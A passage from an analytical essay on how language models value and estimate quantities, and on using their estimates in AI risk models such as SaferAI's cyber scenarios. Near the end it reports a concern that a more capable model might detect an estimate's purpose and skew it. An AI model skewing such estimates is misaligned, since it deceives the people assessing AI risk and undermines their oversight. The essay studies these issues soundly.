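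Raiyan also compared the models' donations to one named child with their donations to millions of people described by statistics. On average, the models gave more to the child, although GPT-5.2 gave more to the millions. Explaining this bias in the prompt widened the gap from $0.36 to $0.54, because donations to the millions fell while donations to the child stayed the same.

The effect of reasoning depended on what the models reasoned about. With no instruction to reason, models gave the child $0.17 more than the millions. A general instruction to think step by step increased the difference to $0.42. Telling them to consider lives saved per dollar eliminated it. This resembles the finding that calculation makes people more sensitive to amounts.

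### Advice on clean water

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) used a better test, because its larger area contained the smaller one. The study adapted a survey in which American households voted on whether to pay a yearly tax for five years to improve water quality. Six models advised a household how to vote at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000 a year. The improvement covered the river basin around the household's home, another basin of the same size, or a region about 25 times larger that included the home.

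The table shows the estimated yearly tax at which the vote would split evenly, for a household with a $75,000 income and a one-level improvement on a six-level scale. The row for people shows averages from the original survey.

| Adviser or respondents | Home basin | Another basin | Whole region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | $316 | $165 | $300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
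| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |

Sonnet 5 and Terra, the two newest models, passed every formal test that Alexander and Kling could score. But the test for the larger region only requires a model to value it at least as much as the home basin. Sonnet 5 valued an improvement in another basin alone at $462, but extending the improvement from the home basin to the whole region added only $308. Terra followed the same pattern. People valued the whole region no more than their home basin.

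Some of this could be reasonable, since a household may care about one more clean river and much less about the next twenty. But a limited budget isn't the whole explanation, because Sonnet 5 valued a different improvement in the home basin at $1,808. For that improvement and one other, its estimate was slightly lower for the whole region than for the home basin, although the difference wasn't significant.

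Older models did worse. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed a lower value on the whole region than on the home basin in five of the eight comparisons that could be scored. Alexander and Kling point out that cognitive limits may lead people to give such answers, but an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made a mistake.

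Passing the tests doesn't show that a model's values are right. Sonnet 5's values were on average about four times as high as people's, and Terra's were about six times as high. A model could also pass by using a rule of thumb, such as taking a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance.

### Ratings and choices about money

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. They fitted a curve of this form, separately for gains and losses:

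strength of feeling = β × amountᵖ

If p is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating, and if p is 0, the amount makes no difference. When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, p was between 0.01 and 0.37, so a sixtyfold increase, from £0.20 to £12, would multiply the rating by between 1.04 and about 4.5. When two of the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, p rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so the same increase would multiply the rating by 35 to 55.

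The nearly flat ratings aren't necessarily mistakes, because a model given only one amount, such as £5, has no information about whether the other amounts go up to £12 or £12 million. The same was true of people in the bird study.

The models' choices were more sensitive to the amounts than their ratings were. Each choice was between a sure sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure sum, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings varied least, took the gamble 54% of the time when it was worth less. A model's ratings therefore predict its choices poorly, at least with sums this small.

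### Trade-offs between lives

*Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred how models value lives from their choices between outcomes. For each group of people, it fitted a logarithmic curve:

utility = a × log₁₀(number of lives) + b

On this curve, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from 100,000 to a million. The paper used the curves to calculate "exchange rates" between groups, and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan.

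Insensitivity to numbers can make exchange rates between lives in different groups look extreme. Suppose a model's preference for one group is worth 0.5 units of utility. If a tenfold increase in lives adds 1 unit, one life in the preferred group is worth about three in the other (10^0.5). If a tenfold increase adds only 0.25 units, one life is worth 100 (10²). The preference is equally strong in both cases, but utility rises more slowly with the number of lives in the second.

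Exchange rates also depend on how the question presents the numbers. When one online critic reworded the choices so that each option included how many people would die as well as how many would live, GPT-4o's rate fell from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently in different deployment settings, so an exchange rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

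Models respond to the number of lives at stake in some moral dilemmas. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models decided whether to sacrifice some people to save others. Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one person for every ten killed, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten for every one killed. Many models became less sensitive to the numbers when given the dilemmas as images instead of text.

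### Forecasts across thresholds and dates

Forecasts are easier to check than valuations because the laws of probability rule out some combinations of answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) used quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest and the men's 100 m world record time. Early models broke such rules, for example by forecasting sports records that moved back and forth. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) included the more general rule that an event can't be more likely than one it implies.

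A newer paper, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied this rule to GPT-5.1 with web search. For each ForecastBench question, another model wrote a series of related events in which each implied the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%. On average, GPT-5.1's probability for an event exceeded its probability for the next by 1.9 percentage points, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. A small model trained to revise the forecasts by comparing the reasoning behind them reduced this average violation to 0.3 points and improved the Brier score by 9%. Without access to the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 3%.

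However, this test checks only the order of the probabilities. A model that gave a 30% chance to every margin of victory would pass, even though its answers don't depend on the margin. To test sensitivity, researchers need to know how often candidates reached each threshold. If 40% of candidates won by at least 1% and 10% won by at least 5%, a model's average probability should fall by 30 points between the two thresholds. Researchers couldn't test this for most of the generated questions in the GPT-5.1 study because they didn't collect the outcomes. There is therefore little evidence on whether models' probabilities change by the right amount.

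Most work on time horizons concerns choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options for different stated horizons. Claude models chose the long-term option at most 3% of the time at every horizon under ten years and 99% of the time at ten years.

A sudden jump like this can be correct. By the paper's standard, a model should always choose the short-term option for horizons of one to five years and the long-term option for ten years or more. The paper nevertheless concludes that the Claude models applied a simple ten-year cutoff without working out whether the long-term option would pay off in time. Options that pay off after three or fifteen years would be a good test of this, because the cutoff would then give wrong answers.

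### Valuation errors and estimation errors

Misjudging the size of a problem is different from ignoring its size when judging how much it matters. Suppose a flood will displace 100,000 people and emergency help costs $50 per person, so the right budget is $5 million. One model estimates that the flood will displace 10,000 people, multiplies correctly and recommends $500,000. Another correctly estimates 100,000 people but recommends $500,000 for a flood of any size.

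Both recommendations are ten times too low, but for different reasons. A user could tell the models apart by stating the number of people in the prompt and then changing it. The first model's recommendation would change in proportion, while the second's would stay the same. Searching for better data could correct the first model, but the second must be told explicitly to multiply the cost per person by the number of people.

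The published tests show that these errors can occur separately. Raiyan stated the number of victims, and Marks and Vollberg stated the amounts of money, so poor estimates can't explain the flat answers in those tests. In Sentinel's Grand Canyon question, however, the model handled the quantities sensibly but started from a wrong figure for concrete.

The two problems could still share a cause, since magnitude compression also makes a model's answers vary less than they should. But compression may occur because the model doesn't know the quantity, whereas the prompt in the valuation tests states it. A general difficulty with representing numbers could explain both problems, but two of the models in the study by Marks and Vollberg gave nearly proportional ratings once they saw the amounts together. A direct test would check whether the models with the flattest valuations also make the largest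 order-of-magnitude errors.

When a model gives nearly the same probability for very different thresholds, it is making an estimation error. Suppose it gives an epidemic a 30% chance of passing 1,000 cases and a 28% chance of passing a million. This leaves only a 2% chance that the epidemic ends up between those two numbers. Researchers could use records of past epidemics to show that these probabilities are wrong, but not to determine how much a government should spend to prevent each case.

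## Using model estimates in decisions about AI risk

Decisions about AI risk require estimates of both the probability of a harm and its size. Laws and company policies already combine the two when they define the worst harms.

### Severity thresholds

SB 53, California's AI safety law, requires large AI developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the same two figures for the law as enacted. Applying the definition requires both a probability judgment, because the risk must be "foreseeable and material," and an estimate of casualties or property damage. The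 definition sets no percentage for the probability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold. It defines a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that caused $20 billion in damage would be 20 times California's threshold but far below OpenAI's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so the definition may change.

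Companies mostly act on what a model can do, without first estimating the deaths or financial losses it could cause. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues object that capability thresholds don't show how much risk a safeguard removes. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Whether that is a good use of money depends on how much damage the monitoring prevents, which capability tests don't measure.

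### A worked risk model

A simple risk model multiplies three factors:

expected yearly damage = attacks per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals launch 1,000 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If a language model puts the chance of success at 8% instead, the estimate rises to $160 million. If it gets the chance right but puts the damage per success ten times too high, the estimate is $1 billion.

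Small probabilities can also be wrong by a factor of ten, and such an error would matter as much as a tenfold error in the damage per success. But an estimate of 5% can be at most 20 times too low, because the true probability can't exceed 100%, while the damage per success has no such limit.

Even the $1 billion answer wouldn't put these attacks over California's threshold, because it is the total for 50 successful attacks at $20 million each, and the law counts damage from a single incident. To apply the law, one needs the chance that one attack causes more than $1 billion in damage, which can't be calculated from the average damage alone. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their risk models. They expect damage per attack to have a fat tail, meaning that rare disasters account for much of the total, but they don't model that tail separately.

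### How errors combine

Because the factors multiply, their errors add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each of the three estimates has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 3. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √3 × 0.5, or about 0.87, a factor of 7. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the formula for n factors is:

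standard deviation of total = 0.5 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

The table shows this for the worked example, using $100 million as the median and assuming that the errors are normally distributed on a log scale.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of total | As a factor | Chance that true damage exceeds $1 billion a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.87 | 7 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 17 | 21% |
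| 1 | 1.50 | 32 | 25% |

Shared bias is worse than independent error because nothing cancels, and asking the model again won't help if its answers share the same error.

Uncertainty also raises the expected damage above the $100 million that a planner would budget for after multiplying three middle estimates. An error that makes the total ten times higher adds $900 million, while one that makes it ten times lower subtracts only $90 million. With independent errors of this size, the mean is about seven times the median, so the expected damage would be about $730 million.

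Most current risk models treat their factors as independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, says this assumption is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Correcting the assumption is difficult because someone would have to estimate the correlation between each pair of factors, and ten factors have 45 pairs.

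The formula can also be wrong. In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter, Fabien, pointed out that attackers will launch many more attacks if attacks are profitable, and that defenders will spend more if losses grow. Fabien would rather ask experts directly about total damage, since they can take such reactions into account. The risk modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. They cited older studies in which breaking a question down gave better estimates, but conceded that multiplying the parts might lose the accuracy gained from narrow questions. They hope to try both methods.

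### SaferAI's cyber risk models

The critics and modellers were arguing about nine risk models that the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. It estimates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step in the attack, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

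The estimates started from a baseline without AI. Experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve cybersecurity test problems of a given difficulty. The process was slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons.

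For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. The model also answered the ransomware questions, so its answers can be compared directly with people's.

Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were often lower than theirs, by up to 70%. An estimate that is 70% lower is smaller by a factor of 3.3, and two such gaps multiply to a factor of 11. In some cases, the human experts' estimates gave an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as Claude's did.

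Small errors in probabilities can also compound. If a model estimates the probability of each of six steps 6% too low, its estimate of the chance that all six succeed will be 31% too low. This is still a much smaller error than being 70% off on a single quantity.

The narrowness of Claude's ranges also affected the results. Murray and colleagues turn the estimates of each quantity into a curve with this mean:

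mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely damage is $2 million. The mean is $6.5 million if the range is $1 million to $30 million, but $2.2 million if the range is $1 million to $4 million. A model that gives too narrow a range can therefore lower the expected damage without changing its best guess. In two of the nine scenarios, the results implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks *less* damaging. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's narrow ranges and partly to its prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

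These results do not show that the human experts were right and Claude was wrong. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions but think the results can help set priorities.

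### The same questions put to other models

*Scalable Delphi* repeated the ransomware study with two panels of five simulated experts, one run on GPT-5.1 and the other on Claude Opus 4.1. Both panels' probability estimates were again close to those of the human experts. The table shows the median estimates of the two counts for the most capable AI in the study. The last column gives their product, which is only a rough guide to the total each panel would have estimated.

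| Source | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Attacks per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 158,000 |

Opus's estimate of the number of attacks is about 19 times GPT-5.1's. Sonnet's quantity estimates tended to be lower than people's and Opus's were much higher, so no single correction would work for every model. The written explanations don't help either, because both panels listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but drew very different numbers from them.

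Disagreement about probabilities was smaller, even among people. In an earlier study that *Scalable Delphi* also repeated, two human panels estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with an AI's help. The panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's differed from one panel's by only 5. For attackers helped by the most capable AI in that study, the human and model panels' estimates ranged from 38% to 82%, which is wide but only a factor of about two.

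### Worms, epidemics and a treaty

Other studies of AI harm have asked people to estimate both probabilities and quantities. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about self-spreading malware that destroys data. When they assumed that AI had made it much easier to develop the exploits such worms need, their median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which policies would reduce the risk most.

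In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. For an epidemic of that size, expected deaths rise from 300 to 1,500 a year.

People have also started asking AI forecasters about AI policy. Alexander asked two specialized systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are spending heavily on such a treaty, thought the question was probably too unusual for these systems and disregarded their answers.

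### Asking for threshold probabilities

A user can ask how likely an incident is to cause more than $1 billion in damage instead of how much damage to expect. This suits the wording of California's law, and Murray and colleagues think decision-makers may prefer it. The SaferAI comparison gives it some indirect support, because the simulated experts agreed with people much better on probabilities than on quantities. But those were the probabilities that steps in an attack succeed, and the chance of a billion-dollar incident is probably much smaller. Lee and colleagues found that models overestimated the probability of rare events in a computer game by a factor of about three to 20. No study has yet shown that threshold questions about AI harm get more accurate answers than direct ones.

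Threshold questions do provide a cheap consistency check, because:

expected damage ≥ threshold × chance of exceeding it

If a model's estimate of expected annual damage is $100 million, but it also gives a 20% chance of more than $1 billion in a year, its answers conflict, because the 20% chance alone implies expected damage of at least $200 million.

### Supplying reference values

The evidence for giving models relevant facts is better. GPT-4's score on Fermi problems tripled when Rahgouy and colleagues supplied the facts, and *Scalable Delphi* reports a similar effect on estimates about AI. GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 18.9 percentage points when it had to recall how often various AI agents succeeded on a cybersecurity benchmark, but by 4.5 when it estimated each agent's result from the other agents' results and descriptions.

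Good reference values for AI harms are hard to find. Attackers don't report their failures and victims often hide attacks, so published values for the same statistic can differ widely. Jackson and colleagues add that figures for attacks made without AI will become harder to collect as more attackers use AI.

A reference value can also mislead if the question is unclear. The ransomware study listed an average ransom of $550,000 when victims pay and said that 30% of victims pay. The researchers meant the question to be about the first figure, but in both model panels, four of the five simulated experts started from the product of the two, $165,000. When the researchers reworded the question, every simulated expert started close to $550,000. A user who saw only the final estimates might have mistaken this misreading for a real difference of opinion.

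### Widening intervals by track record

If a model's intervals contain the true value less often than they should, widening them can correct this. The correction works well on questions similar to those used to set it. It could help with estimates of ordinary ransomware losses, because insurers and police learn many of the outcomes. There are no past AI catastrophes to use for setting a correction.

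Models usually give ranges that are too narrow, so correcting them based on ordinary attacks is still better than using them unchanged. But there is no reason to expect the corrected ranges to contain the true value as often as they should for a kind of attack that has never happened.

### Using several models

Asking several models is useful mainly because they may disagree. A user who asked only GPT-5.1 about ransomware would have missed another model's estimate, which was 19 times as high. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

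Asking one model to answer as several personas is a poor substitute for asking several models. In the ransomware study, the first-round estimates of different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while those of the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4.

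That discussion can also lead a simulated expert to abandon a correct answer. One of Opus's experts had read the ransom question as intended and answered $575,000. After learning that the others' answers were much lower, it called itself an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000. Comparing the answers given before any discussion is therefore better.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models with different structures, as climate scientists do, and trusting results more when the models agree. This is sensible if the models' numbers come from different sources, but if one language model supplies them all, the risk models will share its errors however different their structures are.

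### Testing the decision against a tenfold error

The last safeguard, checking whether a tenfold error would change the decision, works even if the estimate is inaccurate. Suppose a safety measure would halve the $100 million in expected annual damage, saving $50 million a year. If the measure costs $2 million a year, it is worth buying even if the estimate is ten times too high, because it would still save $5 million. If it costs $20 million a year, it is worth buying if the expected damage is $100 million but not if it is $10 million.

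Only the second decision needs a better estimate. A $20 million measure breaks even when expected damage is $40 million, which in the worked model means $800,000 per successful attack. The user therefore only needs to find out whether the damage per attack is above $800,000.

Some errors don't change which of two measures prevents more damage. Halving the number of attacks prevents more damage than cutting their success rate from 5% to 4%, whether each successful attack costs $2 million or $20 million. Jackson and colleagues likewise note that risk models can give different totals for damage and still rank measures in the same order. Ranking measures is probably the best use of the SaferAI results.

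The factor of ten is a convenient choice and does not represent a worst case. Under the earlier table's assumptions, the true damage would be within a factor of ten of the estimate 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they are fully shared. The test also misses harms that the risk model leaves out. Jackson and colleagues suspect that many risk models give only a lower bound because they cover some of the ways things could go wrong but not all. A decision to *relax* a safeguard therefore needs more than a tenfold margin in the estimate.

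### The case for using models anyway

Without a model's estimate, analysts often have only a guess by a few people whose accuracy nobody has measured, or no estimate at all. SaferAI could get human estimates for only one of its nine scenarios. *Scalable Delphi* repeated that elicitation with GPT-5.1 for about $11 in 11 minutes. At that price, an analyst can rerun it whenever new evidence appears or someone disputes an assumption.

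Human experts on AI risk also make mistakes that can be checked. In the epidemic study, most of them expected AI to reach the relevant abilities between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 could already match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test, so the situation for which the experts had estimated 1.5% had already partly arrived.

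SaferAI also argues that rough numbers can be useful before they are accurate. Its example is the first large probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, from 1975. Critics attacked the study's figures, and the US nuclear regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that much of the risk came from seemingly minor events, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident began with such an event. Because the study's assumptions were explicit, reviewers could also challenge them one at a time.

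This is stronger support for putting numbers on risk than for getting those numbers from language models. Fabien also doubts the comparison with nuclear plants, because risk modelling plays a much larger role there than it does for cyberattacks. The SaferAI team agrees that the comparison fails for loss of control over AI, and is taking a more qualitative approach to that risk.

### Estimates that no outcome will score

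The case against using model estimates is strongest for catastrophes that have never happened. Jackson and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because only the disasters that risk models exist to prevent could validate those models. If a company adds a safeguard and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguard worked or the risk was always small.

When there are no outcomes to compare estimates with, researchers mostly check whether a model's estimates agree with those of human experts. A model could pass that test by repeating the experts' mistakes, which it may have learned from their writing. Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that, when the subject is AI itself, the system producing the estimate is closely related to the systems being assessed. A more capable model might even detect the estimate's purpose and skew it.

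The lack of a score also makes it easy to choose the answer one wants. Without lying, a developer could use GPT-5.1 to get a low estimate of ransomware attacks, and a campaigner could use Opus 4.1 to get a high one. Naming the model and fixing the wording of the questions before seeing any answers would limit this. Alexander's response to the treaty forecasts shows the same problem from the user's side. There were decent reasons to doubt the forecasts, but Alexander admits that it looks bad to reject AI forecasters the first time their forecasts conflict with one's own view.

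These objections apply more to some parts of a risk model than to others. In the worked example, police and insurers could eventually count the attacks and average the ordinary losses. Researchers could test how AI affects the chance of success by running a trial in which only some novice hackers get a model's help. Jackson and colleagues recommend this approach for checking risk models piece by piece. Within a few years, people could know whether the estimate of $100 million a year was about right, but not whether the chance of a single attack causing more than $1 billion in damage had been 1% or 0.1%.
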